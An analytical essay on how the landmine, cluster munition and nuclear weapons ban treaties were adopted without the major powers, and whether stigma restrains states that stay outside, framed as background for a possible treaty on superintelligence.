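# Weapons bans adopted without the major military powers, and whether a superintelligence treaty could work the same way

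## How three weapons bans were adopted without the major powers

Since 1997, coalitions of smaller states and campaigners have negotiated outright bans on antipersonnel landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017). Each time, the states that rely most on the weapon objected or stayed away, and nearly all of them still have not joined. Supporters argue that a ban stigmatizes the weapon and so restrains even governments that never sign. Critics call the treaties symbolic or harmful. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, now raises the same question of what a ban can achieve without the states that matter most. The companies building the most capable AI are mainly in the United States and China, and most of the countries that could sign a treaty against superintelligence host none of them.

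All three treaties belong to humanitarian disarmament, which bans weapons because of the harm they do to people, rather than to balance the forces of rival states. An agreement between Washington and Moscow on missile numbers has no effect unless both sign it, but a ban meant to protect civilians can start with any group of states willing to give the weapon up, including poor countries with few weapons and many amputees.

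Before the 1990s, governments usually negotiated weapons bans in a consensus forum, where any one member can block a decision. One such forum is the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the standing body for negotiating disarmament treaties, which had 61 members in 1997. Another is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, whose members meet from time to time to revise the rules. Because one objection stops a text, states that want strong rules must bargain with whichever state wants the weakest. In August 1996, for example, India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty that the Conference on Disarmament had spent more than two years negotiating, and supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote.

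### Landmines, 1996–1997

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, and it can do so decades after a war ends. President Bill Clinton said in the White House's *Remarks by the President on Land Mines* (1997) that these mines killed or maimed more than 25,000 people each year. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental groups formed in 1992, first pressed for a total ban in the CCW. The CCW's review conference opened in Vienna in September 1995 and closed in Geneva on 3 May 1996.

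The conference set technical limits on mines. According to the United Nations' *Further Restrictions on Anti-Personnel Land-Mines Adopted by Review Conference on Injurious Weapons* (1996), every new mine had to contain at least eight grams of iron so that a detector could find it. At least 90 per cent of mines scattered from a distance had to self-destruct within 30 days, and a back-up feature had to ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still worked after 120 days. Governments could delay compliance for older mines by up to nine years. The new rules covered civil wars, which the old ones had not, but armies could still make, export and lay long-lived mines.

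The closing statements show how the veto had worked. Australia's delegate regretted that a small number of states had refused to agree to anything without the long phase-in. Ireland's delegate called the text the "outside limit" of what consensus could secure. UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali pointed out that support for a total ban had grown from 14 countries to 34 in seven months, but the text hardly reflected this. It is less clear which states were to blame. Holly Burkhalter, coordinator of the US Campaign to Ban Landmines, wrote in a later briefing for the Institute for Policy Studies that consensus had let India and China weaken the rules. China did insist on balancing humanitarian concerns against self-defence, but India complained that the rules legitimized "smart" self-destructing mines and asked for a complete ban on remotely delivered mines.

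At the same session, Canada's delegate announced that his government would host a meeting for supporters of a comprehensive ban. At that meeting, held in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, 48 states agreed on a declaration calling for a treaty (Humanitarian Practice Network, *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines*, 1997). Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, then went further than the declaration and invited everyone back to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a finished ban. The lawyer Stuart Casey-Maslen writes that Axworthy did this because he judged that the tradition of consensus would defeat a ban in any UN disarmament forum. In a later speech, reprinted by the Acronym Institute, Axworthy admitted that he had been unsure of the result but thought the risk worth taking.

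Reluctant states had been able to slow negotiations in the CCW by taking part in them. After the invitation, they could either take part on the terms of the states that wanted a ban or watch. A core group of states led the work. Six of them were European (Austria, Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland), and Canada, Mexico, South Africa and the Philippines also belonged. Austria wrote the draft treaty. In December 1996 the General Assembly called for a ban treaty by 155 votes to none, with 10 abstentions, according to *Adoption of the Convention*, the official history of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. The United States was a sponsor of that resolution. In June 1997, 154 states attended a follow-up conference in Brussels, and 97 of them signed a declaration accepting the Austrian draft as the basis for negotiations.

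The ICBL was more closely involved in the drafting than campaigners usually are. At least four governments (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) included a representative of a non-governmental group in their delegations to the final talks, according to *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), a detailed account of those talks. The talks ran in Oslo from 1 to 19 September 1997, chaired by Jacob Selebi of South Africa, with 90 states as full participants and 32 as observers. The rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. Selebi never called a vote, but because he could have, he was free to declare where the majority lay and move on.

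### What the United States asked for at Oslo

The United States largely ignored the process until August 1997, when it announced that it would come to Oslo as a full participant. Burkhalter lists five changes in the package it proposed there: an exception for Korea, a waiver for American "mixed" mine systems, an optional nine-year delay, a right to opt out, and a right to sign with reservations. When Clinton explained himself on 17 September, he mentioned only two: time to phase out existing mines and protection for antitank mines.

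He justified the first by pointing to Korea. He said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of one million only 27 miles from Seoul, and that mines along the demilitarized zone would slow an invasion until reinforcements arrived. No civilians lived in the zone, so in his view these mines were not part of the humanitarian problem. When the other delegations refused an open exception for Korea, the American negotiators dropped it and asked for a nine-year deferral, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. The treaty already gave each member ten years to clear mined land, so the deferral would have let mines stay in Korea for up to 19 more years, according to Time's *No Clean Sweep for Mines*.

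The second demand was to widen the definition of an "anti-handling device", a mechanism that goes off when someone tampers with an antitank mine. The draft banned antipersonnel mines but permitted these devices if they were part of the antitank mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it. Some American antitank weapons scatter both kinds of mine together, so that the antipersonnel mines keep enemy soldiers from removing the antitank mines. The United States proposed adding "or near", which would have made an antipersonnel mine lying beside an antitank mine a legal anti-handling device. One negotiator told Velin that this was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow."

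Clinton complained that the treaty banned American antitank systems but not those of other countries. Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Policy* called this a fallacy, because any device that explodes when someone accidentally disturbs it counts as an antipersonnel mine and is banned. But it also acknowledged that, nearly three years after Oslo, treaty members still hadn't agreed on what counts as an accidental act or which devices are legal, so Clinton's complaint seems to have had more merit than campaigners admitted.

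At Oslo, Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of the United States' demands, and Japan wanted a grace period. The American package failed partly because African states made up about a third of the participants, enough to deny any concession a two-thirds majority. Several of them, above all Angola and Mozambique, were among the most heavily mined countries in the world, and they wanted an early ban without exceptions. Delegates also doubted that concessions would achieve much. Russia and China were not going to sign an unambiguous ban in the foreseeable future, and even a text weak enough for Washington would have been too strong for them. Burkhalter adds that if the strongest army in the world keeps its mines while asking others to give up theirs, every other army has a reason to keep its own. The United States withdrew from the talks on the last working day, before a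 vote that it expected to lose.

Clinton replied that the major producers had not been in Oslo, and that the problem would last until they stopped making and selling mines. This is a serious argument, and critics of such treaties still make it. He promised to seek a global ban in the Conference on Disarmament, beginning with exports. Russia also preferred that forum and described the Oslo text as an obstacle to a truly global ban. But by 2000, according to Human Rights Watch, the Conference had agreed on nothing about mines. The states at Oslo were therefore not giving up a better treaty in those years by going ahead, although this does not prove that a ban without the producers would work.

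On 18 September, 89 states adopted the text. Estimates of how many would sign in December ran from 70 to somewhat over 100, but 122 did. Human Rights Watch (2011), a founder of the ICBL, gives much of the credit to the Nobel Peace Prize, which went to the campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, three weeks after the Oslo conference. It says the prize gave campaigners access to ministers and heads of state. The prize's effect is hard to separate from others, because some of the observer states were already close to signing in September. The day after the text was adopted, Japan's foreign minister was arguing that his country could not sensibly pay to clear mines in Cambodia and reject the treaty, which Japan went on to sign. The treaty, also called the Ottawa convention and from here on the Mine Ban Treaty, entered into force on 1 March 1999.

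### Cluster munitions, 2007–2008

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters many small bomblets over a wide area. Those that fail to explode lie in fields and streets and act much like mines. Governments tried to negotiate rules for them in the CCW in the early 2000s, but by 2006 the attempt was clearly failing. Norway then followed Canada's example and invited states to Oslo in February 2007, where 46 of them committed to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 prohibiting cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The Acronym Institute noted that the 46 included France, Germany and the United Kingdom, although all three had used or produced the weapon.

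A core group of seven (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru) managed the text of the Convention on Cluster Munitions through conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. The Wellington conference drew 122 states, according to Disarmament Insight's *From Welly to Dublin* (2008). Negotiations ended in Dublin on 30 May 2008, when 107 states adopted the convention. It opened for signature in Oslo that December and entered into force in August 2010.

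The phrase about unacceptable harm had left open which weapons the treaty would cover. The Dublin text bans nearly all cluster munitions, but exempts some with fewer than ten bomblets, each of which must pick out a single target and be able to disarm itself. The United States stayed away from Dublin, but its allies wanted to be able to fight beside American forces without breaking the law. They obtained an article that lets members join military operations with states outside the treaty. The landmine negotiators in Oslo had refused to accommodate the United States itself, but this concession to its allies probably made it easier for much of NATO to sign.

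### Nuclear weapons, 2013–2017

The nuclear ban had a different starting point because the main possessors had already signed a treaty on nuclear weapons. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and commits its members to pursue disarmament. By about 2010, many of the other members had concluded that the five were not honoring that commitment. Norway, Mexico and Austria set out to shift the debate from the balance of forces to what a nuclear explosion does to people.

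Norway hosted the first conference in Oslo in March 2013, where 127 states heard evidence on blast, burns, radiation and famine. The chair concluded that no state or international body could cope with the immediate emergency after a detonation. At the second conference, in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, the Mexican chair called for a diplomatic process leading to a legally binding instrument. The third met in Vienna in December 2014 with 158 states, including the United States and the United Kingdom for the first time. At the end, Austria issued a pledge to "fill the legal gap" for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons and invited other states to join. The pledge became known as the Humanitarian Pledge, and 127 states eventually backed it.

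Supporters of the pledge could not start negotiations in the usual forums. The 2015 NPT review conference ended without an agreed document, and the Conference on Disarmament could not agree on a programme of work. Supporters therefore turned to the General Assembly, which set up a working group in Geneva that was open to all states and could decide by vote. The nuclear-armed states boycotted it. In August 2016 the group recommended negotiations by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions, and on 23 December the full Assembly approved them by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions. In an earlier committee vote, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and Israel voted against, China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted in favour.

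No state voted against the 1996 landmine resolution. Even governments that did not intend to give up their mines soon, including the United States, accepted a ban as the eventual goal. By contrast, thirty-five states opposed even starting talks on a nuclear ban. Many of them were umbrella states, which have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's for their defence.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations on the nuclear weapons ban treaty, which took four weeks in New York between March and July 2017. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part. Sanders-Zakre (2017) reports in *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* that the hardest arguments were about scope and inspection. Cuba and Iran wanted to prohibit financing nuclear weapons and moving them through a member's territory, which Brazil and Mexico opposed. Sweden and Switzerland wanted stricter safeguards,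 which Brazil also resisted. Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica, who presided, left out the disputed proposals to keep support broad.

On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) by 122 votes to one, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands, which had demanded the vote, voted against because it judged the treaty incompatible with its NATO obligations, partly unverifiable and a danger to the NPT. On the same day the United States, the United Kingdom and France declared that they did not intend "to sign, ratify or ever become party to it". Whyte Gómez replied, in UN News' *UN conference adopts treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2017), that the NPT had also begun with few members and that nobody had then imagined all five nuclear-weapon states would join. France and China joined only in 1992, but the comparison is weak because the United States,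 the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom helped write the NPT and belonged from the start, and because it let all five states keep their weapons while disarmament talks went on. The TPNW entered into force on 22 January 2021, 90 days after the fiftieth ratification.

### What the three treaties contain

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions | TPNW |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibits** | Use, development, production, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer; helping anyone else to do these things | The same acts | The same acts, plus testing, threats of use and hosting another state's weapons |
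| **Requires** | Stockpile destruction within 4 years; clearance within 10 (extensions possible); victim assistance from states "in a position to do so" | Stockpile destruction within 8 years; clearance within 10 (extensions possible for both); victim assistance from each affected member | Elimination of any nuclear weapons; removal of any foreign ones; victim assistance; clean-up of contaminated land |
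| **Verifies by** | Annual self-reporting; requests for clarification; fact-finding missions by majority vote | Annual self-reporting; requests for clarification; no fixed inspection procedure | Safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency; for disarming states, an authority for members to designate |
| **Major powers outside** | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | All nine nuclear-armed states; also NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Australia |

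The United Kingdom and France, two of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, belong to the landmine and cluster munition treaties but reject the nuclear ban. "Without the major powers" therefore describes the nuclear ban more accurately than the other two. The Mine Ban Treaty still had 162 members in November 2026, after five European withdrawals, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

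Verification divided supporters of the landmine ban more than any other issue. Germany wanted something close to real inspection. Mexico at first firmly opposed it, partly on legal principle and partly on practical grounds. Others thought a humanitarian treaty needed a clear norm more than inspectors. Under the compromise, a member that suspects another of cheating sends it a question through the UN Secretary-General, and the other has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, a meeting of the members can decide by majority to send a fact-finding mission, which may arrive on 72 hours' notice and stay for up to 14 days. A senior diplomat who had not been at Oslo told Velin that the scheme tried to cover things nobody could track. Mines can be made without a large plant and, unlike a large nuclear missile, are easy to smuggle and hide.

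Under the TPNW, members without nuclear weapons must keep at least a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors already check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its weapons and then join. It can also join first, if it takes the weapons off operational status immediately and submits, within 60 days, a plan with deadlines for destroying them. No state has done either, and the treaty lets members choose the body that would verify the dismantling.

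All three treaties forbid reservations, so a government cannot join and exempt itself from particular articles. A state can withdraw from the mine and cluster munitions treaties after six months' notice, and from the nuclear weapons treaty after twelve. If it is at war when the notice period ends, it stays bound until the war is over.

### Whom a treaty binds

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state without that state's consent. A state that has ratified or acceded to a treaty is a state party, and one that has not is a non-party. Russia and Myanmar are non-parties to the Mine Ban Treaty, so they do not breach it when they lay antipersonnel mines. The general laws of war still apply to them, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

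The treaties affect non-parties indirectly, by limiting what members may do for them. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids members to transfer mines to non-parties or to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it prohibits. A non-party that wants to store its mines on a member's territory, or lay them in a joint operation with a member, is therefore constrained by that member's obligations. The Dublin negotiators eased this difficulty with their article on joint operations.

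The other way a prohibition can reach outsiders is through customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything. A rule becomes customary when states generally follow it and do so because they believe the law requires it. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice accepted that a treaty rule can become customary, but only if state practice is extensive and virtually uniform and includes the states whose interests the rule specially affects. Even then, on the usual view, a state is not bound if it objected openly and consistently while the rule was forming.

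A weapons ban becomes customary international law when states generally follow it and accept it as legally binding. Both conditions are hard to meet without the major powers, because the states outside the treaty have the most relevant practice and object most strongly. The customary ban on using chemical weapons grew out of a 1925 protocol that Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union had all joined by 1930. The landmine ban has not had that support. In 2005, a large study of customary humanitarian law by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which had campaigned for the landmine treaty, concluded that custom did not yet prohibit antipersonnel mines because too many states outside the treaty still claimed the right to use them.

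Nuclear weapons are even further from a customary ban. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found no customary rule against their use as such, partly because a substantial group of states still adhered to nuclear deterrence. The United States, the United Kingdom and France tried to prevent such a rule from developing by stating on 7 July 2017 that they would not accept any claim that the TPNW reflects customary law or contributes to its development.

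## The case that a ban restrains states that never join it

Supporters of these treaties accept that a ban creates no legal duty for a government that refuses to join. They rely on stigma, meaning shared condemnation that makes a weapon harder to use, make, fund or defend, even outside the treaty. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition of non-governmental groups that campaigned for the TPNW, wrote in *The Nuclear Weapon Ban Treaty* that it expected new rules to have a major impact beyond the countries that joined at the outset. ICAN expected this because it believed that earlier weapons treaties had changed the policies and practices of states outside them. Article 36 (2014), a British disarmament group, also argued that a nuclear ban could go ahead without any nuclear-armed state and still have significant practical and normative effects.

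In *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, Sauer and Reveraert (2019) write that the treaty's advocates know it will not automatically lead to a world without nuclear weapons, and that their main aim is to start a debate inside the nuclear-armed states and their allies. On this view, a ban can succeed even if no major power signs it, as long as states that haven't joined use the weapon less, keep fewer of them or find them harder to replace.

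### How a norm spreads

Much of the theory behind this claim comes from two articles published in 1998, soon after the Oslo landmine conference. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity, and argue that norms pass through a three-stage life cycle.

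The first stage is emergence, in which people with strong convictions persuade some governments to adopt a new standard. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross, and pressed for the first Geneva Convention. The second stage is the cascade, in which governments copy one another. The last is internalization, in which people take the standard for granted and stop debating it. Few people now debate whether slavery is useful or whether armies may shoot at medics.

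The first governments to adopt a standard have to be convinced that it is right. Later ones may adopt it because they feel pressure to conform, want to look legitimate abroad, or have leaders who want to think well of themselves. Campaigners therefore don't need to persuade every government that a weapon is wrong, only enough of them to make the rest uncomfortable.

Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, found that the landmine campaign persuaded some governments, while others followed because of the kind of state they wanted to be. Scholars had already shown that campaigners could shape what governments wanted on other issues. Price chose landmines as a hard case because one would expect governments to listen to outsiders least on security.

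Finnemore and Sikkink's best evidence for the norm life cycle comes from women's suffrage. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home. After 1930, countries did so even without that pressure. The first twenty states took from 1848 until 1930 to adopt women's suffrage, and about 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. New Zealand, Australia and Finland came first, and more powerful states such as the United States and the United Kingdom followed ten to twenty years later.

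The evidence for a tipping point on landmines is weaker. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted a norm. They place the landmine ban's tipping point in May 1997, when 60 states supported it. But the date depends on what counts as support, because far more governments had already voted for a ban treaty in the General Assembly five months earlier. Finnemore and Sikkink also acknowledge that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will. Scholars noticed the one-third pattern afterwards, so a campaign can't plan around it with much confidence.

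Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states matter more than others. They call a state "critical" if the norm's goal is compromised without it. For landmines, the critical states were those that made or used them, and Finnemore and Sikkink think the cascade could well have started partly because France and Britain decided to support the treaty in mid-1997. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. A cascade needs some critical states but not all of them. The landmine norm, for example, spread after the United States had refused the treaty.

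This part of the theory is less encouraging for the TPNW. Far more than a third of the world's states voted for it in 2017, but none of them had nuclear weapons, and nobody can eliminate nuclear weapons without the states that own them. Supporters of the nuclear ban therefore can't rely on the landmine precedent alone and have to argue that stigma can build up even if no nuclear-armed state joins.

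### How stigma could reach a state outside the treaty

Armies long treated the landmine as ordinary equipment. Campaigners and sympathetic governments try to stop people from seeing a weapon that way, mostly by changing what they compare it with. One technique, which Price calls "grafting", is to attach a new prohibition to one that people already accept. Campaigners could attach a landmine ban to the rule that armies must distinguish civilians from soldiers, which armies had long accepted, because a buried mine can't tell the two apart.

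Campaigners against nuclear weapons make the same argument. ICAN lists nuclear weapons as the latest in a series of banned weapons, after biological weapons, chemical weapons, mines and cluster munitions. Article 36 (2013) called a ban "transformational" because it would place nuclear weapons beside the other weapons of mass destruction, which international law already prohibits. If a ban worked this way, one would expect officials in states that hadn't joined to stop describing the weapon as a normal part of their forces, and military manuals to treat it as an exception that needs special permission.

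The comparison with chemical and biological weapons is weakened by the fact that the United States, Russia and China all belong to the treaties banning them. The strength of those norms therefore doesn't show what a ban can do without those three states. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that a new norm also has to compete with older ones. A nuclear ban competes with the belief, widely held in nuclear-armed states and among their allies, that deterrence prevents war.

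A ban can press states that never join it to justify using the weapon. Before a ban, campaigners have to show why a government should give up a weapon. Price argues that the landmine campaign reversed this burden of proof, so that defence ministries had to show why they needed mines. Other governments, journalists and legislators apply the pressure by asking questions that nobody asked before. The United States felt obliged to explain why it needed mines in Korea, which Finnemore and Sikkink treat as evidence of a norm against mines, since without one it would have had nothing to explain. Clinton's speech of September 1997 fits this argument well, since he took care to mention that no civilians lived in the demilitarized zone.

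If a ban restrains outsiders in this way, we would expect governments that haven't joined to give reasons for keeping the weapon, narrow the circumstances in which they claim to need it, and promise to give it up eventually. Open boasting about its use would be evidence against this effect. But a government can give reasons without changing what it does, and Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish the existence of a norm from a change in behavior. The stronger argument is that each explanation makes later exceptions harder to defend. A government that has defended its mines by pointing to one unusual border will find it awkward to lay them somewhere else.

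*Norms Without the Great Powers* (Bower, 2017) is the fullest study of this effect and covers treaties that the strongest states rejected. Bower focuses on social power, the capacity to shape how others think about the world, rather than military or economic strength. According to a review in E-International Relations, Bower finds that several states outside the Mine Ban Treaty have partly adapted to its norm and support an eventual complete ban. They officially reject the treaty but still have to respond to the expectations it created.

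Bower also cautions that some non-parties try to avoid the treaty by promoting narrower rules elsewhere. A government that does this may be conceding that it can't defend having no rules, as the theory predicts, or it may be building a respectable alternative that lets it carry on much as before. One would have to look at what its army does to tell which.

**Losing the help of allies.** This path works partly through law, so it can have an effect without anyone feeling ashamed. When an ally accepts the TPNW's bans on hosting and assistance, described in the guide *How the TPNW Works*, its ministers and military lawyers have to review what they do for the nuclear-armed state. That state could lose storage sites, training partners or help with planning, even though it has not signed the treaty. The signs would be easy to recognize: weapons leaving an ally's territory, refused requests, and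 joint plans rewritten to leave the weapon out.

But the ally has to join first, and the allies whose help matters most often have the strongest reasons to stay out. The treaties also leave gaps. The TPNW's negotiators left out an explicit ban on transit, so members can disagree about whether letting a nuclear-armed ship pass through their waters counts as assistance. The Convention on Cluster Munitions allows members to take part in joint operations with states outside the treaty, which gives allies less reason to refuse.

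ICAN also describes banks, pension funds and other financial institutions divesting from producers. A treaty helps by giving investors a definition of the unacceptable weapon, so they don't have to invent or defend their own. Manufacturers may then decide that a small product line isn't worth the trouble it causes with investors, customers and staff, which would leave states outside the treaty with fewer suppliers.

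Investors' lists of excluded companies would be the first sign that a ban restrains manufacturers in states outside it, but they are weak evidence. When one fund sells its shares, another investor buys them, and the company is hardly affected unless enough investors leave to make borrowing or raising capital more expensive. Stronger evidence would be a manufacturer closing a production line while its own government still wanted to buy. A diversified company that sells in many countries would be more likely to do this than a state-owned arsenal or a firm whose main customer is the defence ministry, since those have much less to fear from investors.

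**A ban can change the domestic debate in states that never join it.** Sauer and Reveraert see this as the main purpose of the TPNW. In most countries, some legislators, officials and voters already oppose the weapon but are in a minority. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how such people use international norms to strengthen their position. A legislator who wants to cut funding for a weapon can say that most of the world has outlawed it, which is harder to dismiss than a personal objection. Evidence of this effect would include parliamentary motions that cite the treaty, closer budget votes, and export bans adopted by governments that still refuse to join.

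Officials can also carry a norm into government through their professional training. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research on the cleanup of the Mediterranean, where ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. Professional training can also block a norm. The World Bank's many economists resisted projects for basic human needs because they couldn't quantify many of the costs and benefits. A weapons ban could meet similar resistance from military planners, who are trained to measure a weapon's effect on the enemy and may not count a child who steps on a mine ten years later.

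If the domestic argument were won completely, officials would stop proposing the weapon. This success would be hard to observe, because officials who have fully internalized a norm no longer debate it or justify their actions under it. A government may say nothing about a weapon because it would never consider using it, or because nobody has challenged it for doing so. What officials say is therefore useful evidence in the early stages but a poor guide by the end, when it is better to look at whether the government buys, stores and uses the weapon.

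### Why supporters prefer a strict treaty

A government that wants to restrain a weapon can accept concessions to keep the major powers in a treaty, or it can write stricter rules without them. In an article with the same title as the later book, Bower notes that prominent theories of international relations have trouble explaining treaties made without the major powers, because they predict that powerful states will develop and enforce the rules. According to E-International Relations, people have come to accept over the past two decades that strong rules may be better, even if some states might not join.

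One reason is that a complete prohibition is easier to apply. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that putting a norm into law helps it spread because the law makes clear what counts as a violation and how others should respond. Under the technical limits of 1996, a campaigner who found a mine in a field would have needed an expert investigation to show that anyone had broken the rules. Under the Mine Ban Treaty, evidence that a member's troops laid an antipersonnel mine is enough. When a state outside the treaty lays one, it is clearly doing what members have given up.

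Concessions can also make the remaining uses of a weapon look more acceptable. When the major powers sign a treaty that permits some versions of it, they can describe those versions as lawful and approved. India made this complaint about "smart" mines in 1996. A strict treaty gives outsiders no approved version to point to, and if they change their minds later, they will still be joining a complete ban.

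ICAN was also worried about time. *The TPNW Enters into Force*, an analysis from IRSEM, the French defence ministry's research institute, recounts that the campaign first pursued a broader convention on nuclear weapons. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon included the convention in a disarmament proposal in 2008, and a growing number of delegations supported it, but the state of international relations made the convention hopeless. In 2013 ICAN turned to a simple prohibition, which did not require long negotiations or the participation of the nuclear-weapon states. Supporters of the prohibition saw it as a necessary first step towards abolition.

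Supporters also expect to improve a treaty after adopting it. In a speech reported in Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, Williams said that the landmine treaty's remaining problems could be dealt with at its annual meetings and review conferences. She thought the treaty had proved that small and middle powers (the latter being states with diplomatic or economic weight that are not superpowers) could work with civil society on humanitarian problems. If supporters had waited for a better text with more signatures, they would have given up a forum where friendly governments could keep working on the issue.

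These arguments are convincing when the alternative is a weak treaty or none, but negotiating with the major powers sometimes produces a strong one. The 1993 ban on chemical weapons, negotiated by consensus in the Conference on Disarmament, is both strict and nearly universal. The major powers accepted it because they had largely decided that they could do without the weapons. The case for going ahead without the major powers therefore depends on judging that they are far from such a decision and that waiting is unlikely to bring them closer.

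### What stigma could and couldn't prevent

An invented example shows where stigma should have the most effect. Suppose a state uses a weapon whenever its military value exceeds the drawbacks of using it. The state faces ten occasions, on which the weapon's value is 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and the drawbacks of each use amount to 4. It therefore uses the weapon six times, on the occasions worth 5 to 10. Then other states adopt a ban, and the stigma adds 3 to the drawbacks of each use, for a total of 7. Although the state hasn't signed the ban, it now uses the weapon half as often, only on the occasions worth 8, 9 and 10. The stigma has prevented the three uses with the least military value.

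If the state also faced an occasion when using the weapon was worth 50, such as an invasion that threatened its survival, it would use the weapon whether the drawbacks totaled 4 or 7. To prevent that, the stigma would have to add at least 46 to the drawbacks, about fifteen times as much as in the example.

Stigma works best on weapons of modest value, where a small added disadvantage can change the decision. It also removes the least valuable uses first. A state might use a weapon less and less for twenty years and still use it in an emergency, so restraint in peacetime is weak evidence of how the state would behave in a war for survival. This is a particular problem for the TPNW, because governments keep nuclear weapons mainly for such emergencies. They also benefit every day from having the weapons in reserve, without firing any.

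Supporters reply that the example wrongly treats military value as fixed. Price describes the landmine campaign as teaching states what their interests were, and Bower's idea of social power also involves changing how governments think. Commanders were used to treating captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning. Article 36 quotes a similar argument about nuclear weapons, that a ban would speed their "marginalisation as an instrument of policy or defence" and change decisions about acquiring, keeping and modernizing them.

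The reply makes a real difference to the numbers. If stigma also lowers the perceived value of every occasion by 2, the state uses the weapon on only one of the original ten occasions, the one that used to be worth 10. But the emergency is still worth 48. Without more stigma, the state would hold back in the emergency only if the perceived value of using the weapon fell to 7, so its planners would have to conclude that the weapon would hardly help them.

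That could happen slowly if there is a substitute. An army that stops training with landmines and buys sensors and other weapons to guard its borders will find mines less useful when a war comes. A government that believes only nuclear weapons can deter a nuclear attack has no obvious substitute. Supporters of the TPNW would have to convince it that deterrence is less reliable than it thinks, and condemning the weapon doesn't do that by itself.

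## The case that such bans are symbolic or harmful

Critics often call these treaties symbolic. This can mean that governments sign a treaty and carry on as before, or that the treaty has an effect by changing what people are proud or ashamed of. The theory of stigma claims that bans work in the second way, so calling a ban symbolic is an objection only if it changes nothing. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, quoted in the K=1 Project's *Nuclear Weapon Ban Treaty*, makes this kind of claim when he argues that the TPNW can make nuclear weapons less legitimate over time.

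Other critics think the TPNW does harm. Chris Ford, then a senior official on the US National Security Council, told Sanders-Zakre in July 2017 that it would be "ineffective at best" and might be "deeply counterproductive". Harries (2017) argues in *The Real Problem With a Nuclear Ban Treaty* that the treaty may do nothing to bring about a world without nuclear weapons and still weaken the American alliance system. Harries offers this as an answer to supporters who ask how a treaty can be both useless and dangerous.

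### What high compliance can hide

Even when nearly every member complies with a weapons ban, that may be weak evidence that the ban has succeeded. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, written a year before the landmine ban, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted other scholars' finding that states mostly keep their treaties even when nobody punishes violations. They disputed those scholars' conclusion that enforcement hardly matters, because governments mostly choose treaties that require only modest changes from what they would have done anyway.

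Downs and colleagues compare this to school orchestras. A school board member counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music. For a treaty, the equivalent of musical difficulty is "depth of cooperation", meaning how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

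The first two US–Soviet agreements limiting strategic missiles were shallow by this measure, because both governments could comply without changing their plans much. The 1972 agreement froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. The 1979 agreement allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

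A weapons ban can have strict terms and still be easy for its members to follow. Suppose 90 out of 100 states would never have used a weapon, and those 90 join a ban while the other ten go on using the weapon. Compliance is perfect, but this is a selection effect, because the members would have behaved the same way without the treaty.

Now suppose that only 80 states would never have used the weapon. Another ten give it up to join, and ten stay out. The ban again has 90 members and perfect compliance, but this time it has halved the number of states using the weapon, from 20 to ten. The compliance rate can't show this difference, or whether the ten outsiders have become more restrained, as the theory of stigma predicts.

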